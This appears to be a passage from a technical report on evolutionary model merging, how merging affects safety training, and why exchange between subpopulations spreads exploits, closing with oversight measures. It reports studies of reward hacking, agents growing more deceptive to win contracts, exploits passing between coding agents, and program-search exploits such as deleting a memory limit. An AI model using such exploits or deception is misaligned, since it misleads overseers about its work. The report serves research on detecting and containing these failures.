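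A layer of just ten units has more than 3.6 million equivalent orderings, so independently trained networks almost never match. Fine-tuning from a common ancestor avoids the problem because each unit usually keeps the role it had in the ancestor. As Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain, such models also tend to stay in the same basin, a region of weight space where the loss (the measure of error in training) is low throughout. They give a bound for two fully trained parents. The loss of the even average exceeds the parents' mean loss by at most

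(L/8) × (distance between the parents)²

where L limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change. Doubling the distance quadruples the possible damage, but the bound does not imply that distant parents must merge badly.

Gilestro's experiments distinguish how far apart two networks are from whether they have learned conflicting things. Two small image classifiers trained on the same task from different random starts merged almost perfectly once their hidden units were matched. When the two had learned conflicting labels for the same images, matching the units made almost no difference and the merged network was useless. In another test, each network had learned classes that the other lacked, and both had trained apart for up to 6.4 times as long as their original training. Each scored about 50% alone, and the network made by averaging them scored 95.5%.

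Language models behaved similarly. Gilestro taught pairs of specialists opposite conventions for ambiguous requests, such as whether "sort this list" means ascending or descending order. With full conflict, the merged models scored 2%, 12% and 16% on those requests in three runs, while each parent scored 23% to 25%. As with hybrid incompatibility in biology, parts that worked in each parent failed together. Across 39 pairs, the share of questions on which the parents disagreed correlated with the accuracy lost in merging (rank correlation 0.45), but the distance between the parents' weight changes had no detectable correlation with that loss. The sample is too small to establish that disagreement is the better predictor.

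### Evolving the recipe

Early model merging relied on trial and error. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) automated the process with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that adjusts a list of numbers to raise a score. They merged a Japanese language model with two English mathematics models, all three descended from Mistral-7B. Over 1,000 trials, the search adjusted how much each parent contributed and how many of its changes from Mistral-7B to keep. The score was accuracy on 1,069 mathematics problems in Japanese, and an answer counted only if the reasoning was also in Japanese.

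On 250 separate test problems, the merged model scored 52.0%, compared with 30.0% for the best parent. Scores depended heavily on the merging recipe. TIES with standard settings scored 4.4%, and TIES combined with DARE scored 35.2%. In the best recipe, the parents' weightings summed to nearly 2, so it amplified their changes instead of averaging them.

This method evolves the merging recipe while the parent models stay fixed. Merged models never become parents in the weight search, so lineages cannot build up combinations over several generations.

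### How M2N2 breeds models

Model Merging of Natural Niches (M2N2), a method by Abrantes and colleagues, lets merged models become parents. It adds each child it keeps to an archive and draws later parents from that archive.

With a random split point and mixing ratio w, the merge is

child = [mix(A, B; w) before the split, mix(A, B; 1 − w) after it]

Here "mix" means spherical interpolation. At a ratio of 50:50, the split has no effect and the child is an even blend of the two parents. At 100:0, each stretch comes whole from one parent, as in ordinary crossover, so traits stored close together are usually inherited together. Later merges add more splits, so the method does not need fixed groups of weights such as layers.

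M2N2 also changes what counts as fitness. Let s(i, j) be model i's score on training example j, and z(j) the sum of all the archive's scores on that example. The fitness of model i is

Σ c(j) × s(i, j) / z(j)

summed over all examples. The capacity c(j) is the total reward available for an example, and equals 1 when answers are simply right or wrong. The models that solve an example therefore share its reward. In an archive of 15, a model that solves 150 problems that every other model also solves earns 10 points. A model that solves only ten problems, but is alone in solving them, earns the same.

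This rule reduces a variant's advantage as it spreads. If a trait lets a model solve ten problems that no other model can, its first holder earns ten points for them. Once all 15 models have the trait, each earns two thirds of a point for those problems. The selection coefficient s is no longer constant, and a variant loses most of its advantage well before takeover.

The last component pairs parents with complementary strengths. M2N2 picks parent A according to its fitness and then picks B according to an attraction score:

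Σ c(j) / z(j) × max(s(B, j) − s(A, j), 0)

The sum includes only examples on which B does better than A, with more weight on those that few other models solve. If two mathematics models solve the same problems, the attraction between them is zero, however good they are.

### Combining mathematics and web shopping

Abrantes and colleagues tested M2N2 on two language models descended from Llama 2, one specialised in mathematics and the other in tasks such as online shopping in simulated environments. Each search method evaluated 1,000 models on training tasks. The table shows percentage scores on separate test tasks, and the search methods' scores are averages over three runs.

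| Model or method | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping parent | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without pairing | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Plain genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.7 | 83.6 | 60.1 |
| CMA-ES, one mixing ratio per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

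M2N2 has the highest average, and its 3.4-point lead over the plain genetic algorithm is large compared with the variation between runs. Abrantes and colleagues describe both split points and pairing as crucial. The evidence for pairing is weak here, since removing it lowered the average by only half a point, less than the standard deviation with or without pairing. Pairing helped more clearly when they merged two pre-trained digit classifiers.

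The merged model kept nearly all of the shopping parent's skill but lost almost half of the other parent's skill in mathematics. A system that sent each task to the parent better at it would average 81.6, 18 points more than the merged model, but would require keeping both parents.

Gilestro directly compared merging with this kind of routing. On deliberately hard tasks, the average of three specialists with 7 billion weights scored 41%, the same as the best specialist alone, while routing scored 50%. On easier tasks, a merge of three specialists of this size scored 87%, compared with 81% for the best parent. Averaging does little damage when every parent can already do most of the tasks, but it does more when only one parent has a skill.

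### Crossover without protected diversity

Merging also reduces the variation it depends on. If each new model is the equal-weight average of two models chosen at random from the previous generation, the variance of each weight across the population halves every generation. After five generations, only about 3% of the original variance is left, unless mutation or further training adds more.

Abrantes and colleagues evolved small digit classifiers from random weights. A genetic algorithm with crossover did better early in the run than one without it, but then converged sooner on a worse solution. M2N2 used the same crossover and reached the highest accuracy of the merging methods. Its archive soon had at least one model that classified each of most training images correctly, and it kept that coverage. In the experiment with language models, the plain genetic algorithm ended up with an archive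 of almost identical models.

Weakening the competition for examples or shrinking the archive made M2N2 improve faster at first but reach lower final performance. Population-based training had the same trade-off when networks copied the best performers too often.

M2N2 maintains diversity by sharing rewards within a single archive, without subpopulations or migration. Its results support preserving complementary lineages, but they are not evidence about how often separate subpopulations should exchange members.

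The language-model experiment used no mutation, because random changes to the weights of large models rarely help. All its variety came from the two original parents. *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026) builds on the same framework and adds variety by including versions of each model with some weights removed.

### Abilities that nobody scored

A merged model can keep abilities that played no part in selection. Abrantes and colleagues merged four image generators, one trained on Japanese prompts and three mainly on English ones, and scored the results only on Japanese captions. The merged model still responded well to English. On 100 captions given in both languages, its two images for each caption had an average similarity of 0.787, compared with 0.701 for the Japanese parent and less than 0.6 for the others.

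This is weaker evidence of inheritance from the English parents than it seems. The developers copied the entire prompt-processing component from the Japanese parent and merged only the image-generating component. The Japanese parent also seems to have handled some English already, since it scored 0.701 before merging. In addition, the measure reflects consistency between the languages, not how well the model handles English. Even so, selection on Japanese captions alone did not remove the ability to handle English.

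The search by Akiba and colleagues scored only mathematics, but the merge also changed the model's general Japanese ability. Its average on nine general Japanese tests rose to 70.5, from 66.1 for the Japanese parent, although its score on one of them, a test of logical inference, fell from 72.1 to 65.7. Fine-tuning the parents on the same mathematics problems raised their mathematics scores less than merging did and often reduced their general Japanese scores. Gradient descent can overwrite anything that the training data does not exercise, whereas a merge stays closer to combinations of what the parents already had.

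### What happens to safety behaviour

The same tendency can preserve harmful behaviour. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular merging methods and found that they passed on misalignment along with expertise. When the researchers added safety examples to the data that guides the merge, in effect making safety part of the fitness measure, the merged models did well on both safety and expertise.

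Merging two models trained for safety can produce a model that lacks one of their safety skills. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small language model. One copy learned to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and the other learned to refuse prompts designed to get around its safeguards. The researchers then merged the two copies in equal shares.

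| Model | Harm level correct | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Parent trained to rate harm | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Parent trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Spherical interpolation | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

Refusal survived every merge, but the merged models largely lost the ability to recognise degrees of harm. They scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four levels. Testing only refusal, or only the two parent models, would have missed this loss.

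Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the weight changes. The two sets of changes were almost perpendicular, so they did not simply cancel out. But in every layer, training for refusal had changed the weights four to five times as much as training to rate harm. Averaging halved both changes, which left the refusal change at least twice as large as the full harm-rating change. TIES favours large changes even more strongly, because it discards small ones and uses the sign of the larger change when the two conflict.

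The refusing parent had also trained on about 29 times as many examples. When Choudhary and colleagues gave both parents 9,000 examples, the harm ratings still failed under three of the four methods, with at most 10.5% correct. With the fourth method, DARE with TIES, the ratings recovered to 20.0% correct, but the refusal rate fell to 29.2%. The size of the changes seems to matter, but it may not be the whole explanation. One parent had also learned to rate harmful prompts while the other had learned to refuse them, and Gilestro found that such conflicts break merges. Choudhary and colleagues tested only one small model, one pair of skills and equal mixing.

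Results also differ when a tuned model merges with its own ancestor. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to be helpful and safe, with their base models. As intended, the merges reduced the overconfidence that tuning causes. The table gives their results for Gemma-3-12B. Higher scores are better for toxicity safety and worse for hazardous knowledge. The accuracy figures are for spherical interpolation.

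| Share of tuned model | General accuracy (MMLU-Pro) | Toxicity safety (ToxiGen) | Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 42.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 40% | 44.3 | 43.3 | 58.6 |
| 70% | 43.2 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 90% | 41.4 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 100% (tuned) | 39.8 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

Merging in a 10% share of base weights removed about two thirds of the gain in toxicity safety. It removed the whole gain for Qwen2.5-7B, whose score fell from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the base model's 60.3. Hazardous knowledge changed little. A search that selected for general accuracy alone would choose the 40% mixture of Gemma, whose toxicity-safety score is almost the same as the untuned base's.

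In Hu and colleagues' results, several Qwen mixtures score slightly worse than the base model on both safety measures. These results do not quite support their argument that no merge is less safe than the base model, which is already public.

Merging with an ancestor can also restore safety. Fine-tuning a safe model for an ordinary task often makes it easier to misuse, even when the training data is harmless. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) merged such fine-tuned models with their safety-trained originals. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on medical conversations raised its rate of harmful answers on the HEx-PHI test from 1.22% to 38.85%. A weighted average with its ancestor reduced the rate to 4.06% and kept the medical score at 0.57. Farn and colleagues chose the mixing ratio by task performance, so they did not select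 for the improvement in safety.

The choice of merging method made a large difference. The rate of harmful answers was 24.27% after merging with spherical interpolation and 23.41% after merging with DARE. Farn and colleagues chose the mixing ratio separately for each method, so different ratios may explain part of the gap.

The two studies reached opposite results because they mixed in different ancestors. Farn and colleagues used a model that had already had safety training, whereas Hu and colleagues used one from before safety training. A related method called MergeAlign combines a specialist's task vector with a task vector from safety training. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* reports that MergeAlign made medical and financial versions of Llama 3 considerably safer with little or no loss of expertise.

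### Does evolution keep models mergeable?

Abrantes and colleagues suggest that models that evolve together are under strong pressure to stay compatible. A model that diverged too far would produce no viable offspring, stop improving and eventually die out. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

For selection to act this way, models must differ in how well they merge, pass that quality on to their offspring and leave fewer descendants if they lack it. *Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that they differ. It defines a model's mergeability as its average performance on its own task across many merges with randomly chosen partners. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small language model to correct each of several hundred wrong answers it had given to factual questions. Some of these corrections survived nearly every merge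 and others almost none, a wider spread than chance would produce. The most mergeable corrections survived equally well whichever group of partners they merged with.

The best predictor of whether a correction survived was the base model's existing knowledge. Corrections survived more often when the base model already gave the right answer almost as high a probability as its first choice. This may also help explain the results of Choudhary and colleagues, whose base model already refused 28.7% of attacks but rated only 0.3% of prompts correctly. Selecting for mergeability may therefore favour abilities that the common ancestor nearly had over entirely new ones.

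*Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) disputes that mergeability depends on the model alone, because a single score averages over different partners and merging methods. It finds that the same measurable property can help merging with one method and hurt it with another. It also reports a small experiment that adjusted fine-tuning to make models merge better, which suggests that training can change mergeability. Neither study measured whether merged offspring inherit mergeability.

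Gilestro's experiment with a population of language models is relevant to whether models that merge poorly leave fewer descendants. Three lineages each learned one new skill per generation for six generations. Lineages that had to merge with one another every generation fell from 65% accuracy to 27%, while lineages that never merged reached 80%. Merging with their own ancestor from three generations earlier did less harm, leaving accuracy at 66%. Lineages that could reject any merge scoring below the unchanged parent rejected 44% of merges at first and all of them by the end, and finished at 79%.

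These runs did not test the hypothesis, because no lineage could die out. They do suggest that it may hold only where lineages need merging to improve. These lineages could learn every skill by training, so they had little to lose by becoming incompatible. In a further experiment, Gilestro replaced the worst lineage with a copy of the best after each generation, and lineages that never merged still finished slightly ahead of those with optional merging. The pressure to stay compatible should be stronger where merging is the main source of improvement, as in M2N2's language-model experiment, but those models did not train between merges, so they had little opportunity to diverge.

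A direct test would need lineages that keep training, can die out and depend on one another for some skills. A developer could run one such population with merging and one without, then merge pairs of descendants from each. If the hypothesis is right, descendants of the merging population should lose less accuracy when merged than those of the other population, even if both have changed equally since their common ancestor.

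## Why exchange spreads exploits as readily as real improvements

These systems use a score to choose which members to draw on, whichever parts of those members they pass on. Exchange therefore helps an exploit as much as a real improvement if both raise the score equally, arise equally often and work in every subpopulation.

### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies inherit the trait unchanged, it is

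change in mean trait = cov(fitness, trait) / mean fitness

The covariance, cov, is positive if members with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness, and negative if they tend to have lower fitness. Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear* that the equation follows from definitions alone. Members contribute to the next generation in proportion to their fitness, so the trait's new average is mean(fitness × trait) / mean(fitness). Subtracting the old average gives the equation.

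Suppose 10% of programs have an exploit with a fitness advantage of s = 0.1. The trait value is 1 for these programs and 0 for the others. Mean fitness is 1.01 and the covariance is 0.11 − 1.01 × 0.1 = 0.009, so the exploit's share rises by about 0.9 percentage points. The selection equation gives the same result.

The trait can also be a program's worth to the developers. If an ordinary program is worth 1 and the exploit lowers that worth by 0.2, average worth falls by about 0.0018 in that generation. A real improvement that had the same s but added 0.2 would raise average worth by the same amount. Both variants spread equally fast because worth affects selection only through the score.

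The full equation also has a transmission term for differences between parents and their copies, including newly invented exploits. In one set of Vesper runs, 7.8% of programs were exploits. If 7.8% of the copies of clean programs acquired the exploit in the example, its share would rise by another 7 percentage points, far more than selection adds.

Some critics consider the equation empty, like a footballer's answer that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that the equation defines selection and isn't meant to predict it. A developer can use it to calculate how much of an exploit's past rise came from selection, but to make a forecast, they would also need to know how the covariance will change.

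In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) tested the equation on language models during reinforcement learning. Here the population is the set of a model's possible answers, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer. Only correct answers earned a reward, whether or not they matched the suggestion.

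When suggestions were right at least half the time in training, five of nine runs ended with a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in tests. When suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, they had almost no effect by the end. The published example has four options, so following suggestions beats guessing only if they are right more than a quarter of the time. Soubki and colleagues call the habit of following suggestions hitchhiking, but it could raise the reward by itself, which makes it closer to an exploit. The equation's estimates, averaged over three runs, came within 0.016 of the measured changes in every condition.

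### Selection on a flawed test

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models that each hold a set of beliefs. Every belief has a test score and a true value, but only the test scores affect which models the simulation copies. A deceptive belief has a positive test score and a negative true value.

One version drew beliefs from three groups. Benign and deceptive beliefs both averaged 0.7 on the test, but their true values averaged 0.7 and −0.7, respectively. Neutral beliefs scored lower on the test. Selection on the test could therefore remove neutral beliefs, but it gave benign beliefs no advantage over deceptive ones. Deceptive beliefs made up an average of 32% of the final population when the deceptive group supplied 10% of the initial mix, and 55% when it supplied 50%.

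The rise from 10% to 32% probably overstates the effect of selection. The first figure counts only beliefs drawn from the deceptive group, while the second counts every belief with a positive score and a negative value, including any from the other groups. A simpler version allows a fairer comparison. When test scores and true values were unrelated, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from about 25% to 35%.

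Stronger selection sped up the process far more than it changed the outcome. In the simpler version, the strongest selection settled the outcome almost immediately, but the final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21% at every strength tested. Mutation made the strength of selection matter more for test scores. Under strong selection, the final score was 38% higher with mutation than without, but the average true value was still slightly negative.

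Improving the test during the run lowered the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining this with mutation and questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered the share by 8.7 points without a detectable loss in score. Eicher's model has a single type of evaluator and no subpopulations, so it is evidence about selection on a flawed score, not about exchange.

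Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a proof for a related case. In this theory, AI systems design their successors, and humans decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive. That amount is the system's fitness. Harris assumes that capability and the deception of evaluators each add to it:

fitness = capability + deception

When capability and deception both add to fitness, evolution drives both to their highest reachable values under certain conditions. If capability can add up to 10 and deception up to 3, a system can reach the maximum fitness of 13 only by having the most of both. The proof requires that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy that only ever copies itself. Without further assumptions, fitness may not rise at all.

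The result also depends on capability and deception being independent. If the most deceptive systems could reach a capability of only 6, their total of 9 would lose to an honest system's 10. The theory does not cover exchange, because Harris leaves out merging, recombination and communication between systems. Harris suggests that objective, automated scoring could remove selection for deceiving human judges, but accepts that it would not prevent exploits of the score.

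### A model with 12 subpopulations

Suppose that an exploit has a chance of 0.001 per generation of arising in each of 12 subpopulations, and that it takes over any subpopulation in which it arises. In isolation, the chance that a given subpopulation is affected within 300 generations is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

On average, the exploit affects about three of the 12. With free exchange, it needs to arise only once to be able to reach all of them. The 12 subpopulations have 3,600 chances between them, so the probability that it arises somewhere is

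1 − 0.999³⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

Isolation does not lower this 97%. It limits how far the exploit spreads, usually leaving most subpopulations clean.

The calculation for free exchange ignores the time an exploit takes to spread. If an exploit takes 100 generations to reach every subpopulation, it has to arise in the first 200 generations to spread completely before the run ends, and the chance of that falls to 91%. If it takes 200 generations, the chance falls to 70%.

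These figures also apply to a real improvement that arises as often as the exploit and has the same score advantage. The table shows how they change when a variant is rarer or more common.

| Chance of arising per generation | Average share affected in isolation | Chance of reaching all with free exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3% | 30% |
| 0.001 | 26% | 97% |
| 0.01 | 95% | Nearly 100% |

Exchange increases the spread of rare variants most, in relative terms. If exploits are common and real improvements are rare, isolation gives little protection from the exploits and keeps most subpopulations from getting the improvements.

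An exploit and a real improvement may also compete. Suppose each has a 0.001 chance of arising per generation, both have the same advantage, and whichever appears first keeps the other out. With free exchange and instant spread, each has about a 50% chance of taking over all 12 subpopulations. In isolation, an average of 2.7 subpopulations end up with the exploit, 2.7 with the improvement and 6.6 with neither. The two do equally well in both cases, but isolation gives a 95% chance that at least one subpopulation has the improvement.

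The Price equation explains why the exploit does not spread beyond an isolated subpopulation. Gardner describes how biologists can divide the covariance into a part within groups and a part between them. Once everyone in a subpopulation has the exploit, its members no longer differ, so the part within the group is zero. If isolated subpopulations also stay the same size, they all leave the same number of copies, so the part between groups is zero too. Migration makes the part between groups positive when subpopulations with higher scores send out more successful migrants.

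### When subpopulations use different evaluators

The model so far gives a trait the same advantage in every subpopulation. This changes if each subpopulation has its own evaluator with its own flaw, and a migrant can enter only by outscoring a local member on the local evaluator. An exploit that works on one evaluator then gives no advantage elsewhere. Even with free exchange, exploits affect only about three subpopulations on average, while a general improvement still has a 97% chance of arising and can reach all 12.

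Fewer evaluators give less protection. In the table, subpopulations share evaluators in equal groups, and each exploit works on only one evaluator.

| Number of evaluators | Average number of subpopulations with an exploit | Chance that all 12 have one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 97% |
| 2 | 10.0 | 70% |
| 3 | 8.4 | 34% |
| 6 | 5.4 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 3.1 | About 1 in 11 million |

The local test is essential because, without it, an exploit that doesn't lower scores under the new evaluator can still build up through migration. Even with the test, an exploit can spread by being copied along with a general improvement.

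*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some evidence that a second evaluator can expose exploits. During training on medical and science questions, a language model, the verifier, marked answers against a list of criteria. A separate panel of judges also marked them. With a weak verifier, which agreed with the panel's majority 76% to 82% of the time, the reward rose sharply while the panel's marks improved much less and levelled off. A verifier with 92% agreement reduced the problem but did not end it. The experiment had no migration, but gains that the panel rejects would not help a migrant in a subpopulation that the panel scored.

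Changing the evaluator over time filters traits in a different way. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models copies of an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In its example, 80% of generations allow only the copies that complete the task to reproduce, and the other 20% allow only those that follow the rule. A lineage that always chooses the task dies out the first time the rule is used for selection, on average in the fifth generation.

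However, in the lineage that grows fastest in the long run, 80% of copies choose the task over the rule. By analogy, an evaluator that catches an exploit in one generation out of five might remove lineages that always use it but keep those that use it most of the time. The figure is exactly 80% only if every copy faces the same test and copies that fail leave no descendants.

### Shared flaws and global rankings

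Using different evaluators does not stop an exploit that works on all of them. If one in ten exploits in the 12-subpopulation model works on every evaluator, such exploits arise with a chance of 0.0001 per generation in each subpopulation, and there is a 30% chance that one arises and can reach every subpopulation. The local tests also make widespread exploits harder to detect, because the exploits that spread are the ones the evaluators miss.

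*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a flaw shared across many tasks. Language-model agents competed in pairs for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent had a private profile with its true skills, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played the client and chose between the bidders using only what they said. It also audited the bidders by comparing their statements with their profiles. After a bidding session, an agent reflected on the outcome and rewrote its own instructions once.

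The table shows the results when the instructions neither permitted nor forbade deception. A turn counts as deceptive if it contains at least one false claim.

| Model | Contracts won, before | Contracts won, after | Deceptive turns, before | Deceptive turns, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
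| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |

Deception became more common in every model, but each had already made a false claim in at least 84% of sessions before the rewriting. The increase in wins is also hard to interpret. The "before" figures match those from contests with a single proposal per bidder, where the two bidders' win rates add up to at most 12%, even though the client had instructions to name a winner.

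Each agent changed its own instructions, no agent copied another, and no system replaced the losers. The increase in deception therefore belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation.

Ying and colleagues also tested strategies developed in one scenario on nine others. Gemini and Qwen agents that had been encouraged to deceive won every contract, while Qwen agents encouraged to be honest won 67%. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception generalises better than honesty. But the client was the same model in every scenario and never saw the private profiles, so a false promise could work in all of them.

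Human clients might not have done much better. In 50 sampled sessions, human experts who judged the bids agreed with GPT-4o's choice 96% of the time. To catch this kind of deception, a second evaluator would need information the first lacks, such as the bidders' true costs.

A single global ranking also defeats the filter if it compares raw scores from different evaluators, because an exploit that scores 95 on a flawed evaluator ranks above a sound program that scores 90 on a strict one. Even without migration, choosing one overall winner can select an exploit, as happened in the longest CacheCraft search.

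### What experiments have measured

No published experiment seems to have varied migration between subpopulations in an AI search and measured the spread of an exploit. The closest is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which studies cheating in teams of AI agents. It varies whether the connections between agents are clustered or random, and whether honest agents stay silent or post warnings. Its largest networks have 256 agents, including one planted cheater. But the cheat spreads because agents see and imitate their teammates' submissions, not because a system copies high scorers and replaces the rest.

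*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) confirms that agents can pick up exploits from shared information. In one experiment, a clean agent and an agent that exploited its tests solved the same tasks separately, then recorded their programs and results in a shared memory that the clean agent could consult in later rounds. Exploits spread most to Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7, and less to several other models, including Claude Opus 5. In another experiment, clean coding agents wrote exploits when they followed plans from an agent trained to use exploits. Limiting exchange to descriptions and advice therefore does not reliably keep exploits out.

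*Differential impact of simultaneous migration on coevolving hosts and parasites* reports an experiment that varied the migration rate of bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them. The phages could infect a wider range of bacteria as the migration rate rose to about 1%, after which the range levelled off. This relationship disappeared when the analysis left out populations without migration. The experiment is therefore evidence that some migration has a different effect from none, but not that the range grows steadily with more migration.

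Theory suggests that isolation can sometimes select against a harmful trait. According to the review *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, most models predict that parasites become less harmful to their hosts when movement is restricted, because highly harmful strains use up the hosts around them and cannot easily reach new ones. *Social Bacteriophages* describes a similar conflict. Phages that infect too aggressively outcompete restrained ones within a group, but their group eventually loses to groups of restrained phages if few phages move between groups. The covariance between aggression and fitness is then positive within groups and negative between them. An exploit in AI search usually raises the scores of its whole subpopulation, so its covariance with fitness is positive both within and between subpopulations, unless the developer compares subpopulations on a measure that the exploit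 does not raise.

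## Oversight of populations that exchange members

An overseer (whoever is responsible for catching unwanted traits in a run) can act before the search starts, while members move between subpopulations, and after a bad member has spread. The table lists the main measures in roughly that order. "Tested" means researchers have tried the measure in an AI system, though not necessarily in one with migration.

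| Measure | Evidence that it limits unwanted traits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Harden the evaluator | Tested in AI systems | Developers' time, less freedom to search |
| Use different evaluators | Inferred from biology, plus an AI test without migration | More evaluators to build |
| Set migration rate and topology | Inferred from biology | Slower spread of improvements |
| Inspect members before they migrate | Tested in AI systems, on all new programs | Computing, wrongly rejected programs |
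| Restrict what may cross | Mostly untested | Loss of useful traits |
| Keep an isolated reserve | Inferred from biology | Computing that the main search cannot use |
| Record lineages and remove descendants | Records tested, removal untested | Storage, lost progress |
| Test merged models afresh | Tested in AI systems | More testing |

### Harden the evaluator before the run

Fixing a flaw in the score removes an exploit's advantage in every subpopulation at once. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three program-search systems on ten problems in computer systems research and had to fix several such flaws. One task was to spread the parts of a language model, called experts, evenly over many processors. The search achieved a good balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight, so the researchers required at least one copy of every expert.

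Researchers evolved job schedulers on a single pattern of computer availability, and the schedulers did worse on unseen workloads. Including varied patterns reduced the problem. They advise developers to test programs on varied workloads, keep separate validation data, and penalise long programs to discourage stored answers.

Cheng and colleagues also found that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the language model could rewrite whole files instead of making limited edits. In one task, a full rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and the program caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. In a data-transfer task, rewritten programs left out some of the data and so cut the apparent cost by 90%. They recommend starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. They give examples rather than exploit rates,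 so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Limits on editing work only if the system enforces them, which the CacheCraft searches did not. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, tells developers to check that protected code is unchanged. It also recommends several other checks:

- Reject programs that use functions such as `eval` and `exec`, which can run hidden code.
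- Run each program twice on the same input and check that the outputs match.
- Be suspicious of a program that finishes in microseconds, because it probably contains a stored answer.
- Keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model cannot see.
- Fix the random seeds during the search, then test the winners on held-out data.

The last item needs both parts because fixed seeds make scores comparable but also let the search adapt to one particular set of test cases.

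The guide warns that a search may ignore a rule if the gain in score from breaking it exceeds the penalty. For example, if a violation adds 10 points to the score and counts as 2 units of penalty, the penalty's weight must be more than 5 points per unit to outweigh the gain. Google Cloud suggests raising the weight substantially and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that violations make a solution invalid.

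None of these checks covers a flaw that nobody has thought of, and the guide gives no success rates.

### Give subpopulations different evaluators

If a migrant must beat a local member on a different evaluator, exploiting its home evaluator no longer helps it. Bt refuges and the experiment with a second panel of judges support parts of this idea, but no one has tested it with migration.

A developer could create different evaluators with little extra work by using different subsets of a varied set of tests. With 12 workloads and four subpopulations, each subpopulation could use nine workloads and leave out a different three. A program that had memorised its home workloads would then be tested on three unfamiliar ones out of nine wherever it migrated. Using fewer workloads would make the scores noisier. If the workloads contribute independent errors of similar size, an average over nine has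 about 15% more error than an average over 12.

This division would not stop an exploit of scoring code shared by all the workloads. To stop such an exploit, the evaluators need to measure success in different ways.

### Set the migration rate and topology

Infrequent migration along few links gives an overseer time to find an exploit before it spreads to every island. Suppose 12 islands form a one-way ring, each sends its best program to the next island after every 50 new programs, and the overseer audits the population after every 100. An exploit that arises just after an audit can cross at most two links before the next audit, so it reaches no more than three islands. If every island instead sends its best program to all the others, the exploit can reach all 12 in the first migration.

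Improvements spread just as slowly. In the ring, a useful program takes 11 migrations, or 550 new programs, to reach every island, compared with 50 new programs under full connection.

The evidence that slow migration delays the spread of exploits comes from population genetics and search theory. CodeEvolve compared topologies by score and did not measure exploits. Slow migration also has little effect when language models write the same exploit independently on many islands, or when the developer picks a single winner by score from all the islands.

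### Inspect members before they migrate

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* reports a test in which Vesper's second agent, which checks every new program for exploits, rejected 29 of 352. Inspecting only migrants would require fewer checks. If five islands each send one program after every 50 new programs across all islands, there would be 35 migrants among 352 programs. But programs with exploits could then take over their home islands, and they would probably be overrepresented among the migrants because migrants are top scorers.

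Suppose that 29 exploits come up for migration and the screen catches each with probability p. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − p²⁹

| Catch rate | Average number missed | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.9 | 95% |
| 99% | 0.29 | 25% |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 3% |

The screen would have to catch about 99.8% of exploits to bring the chance down to 5%. One missed exploit can be enough, because it can enter a new subpopulation, outscore the local members, and spread from there.

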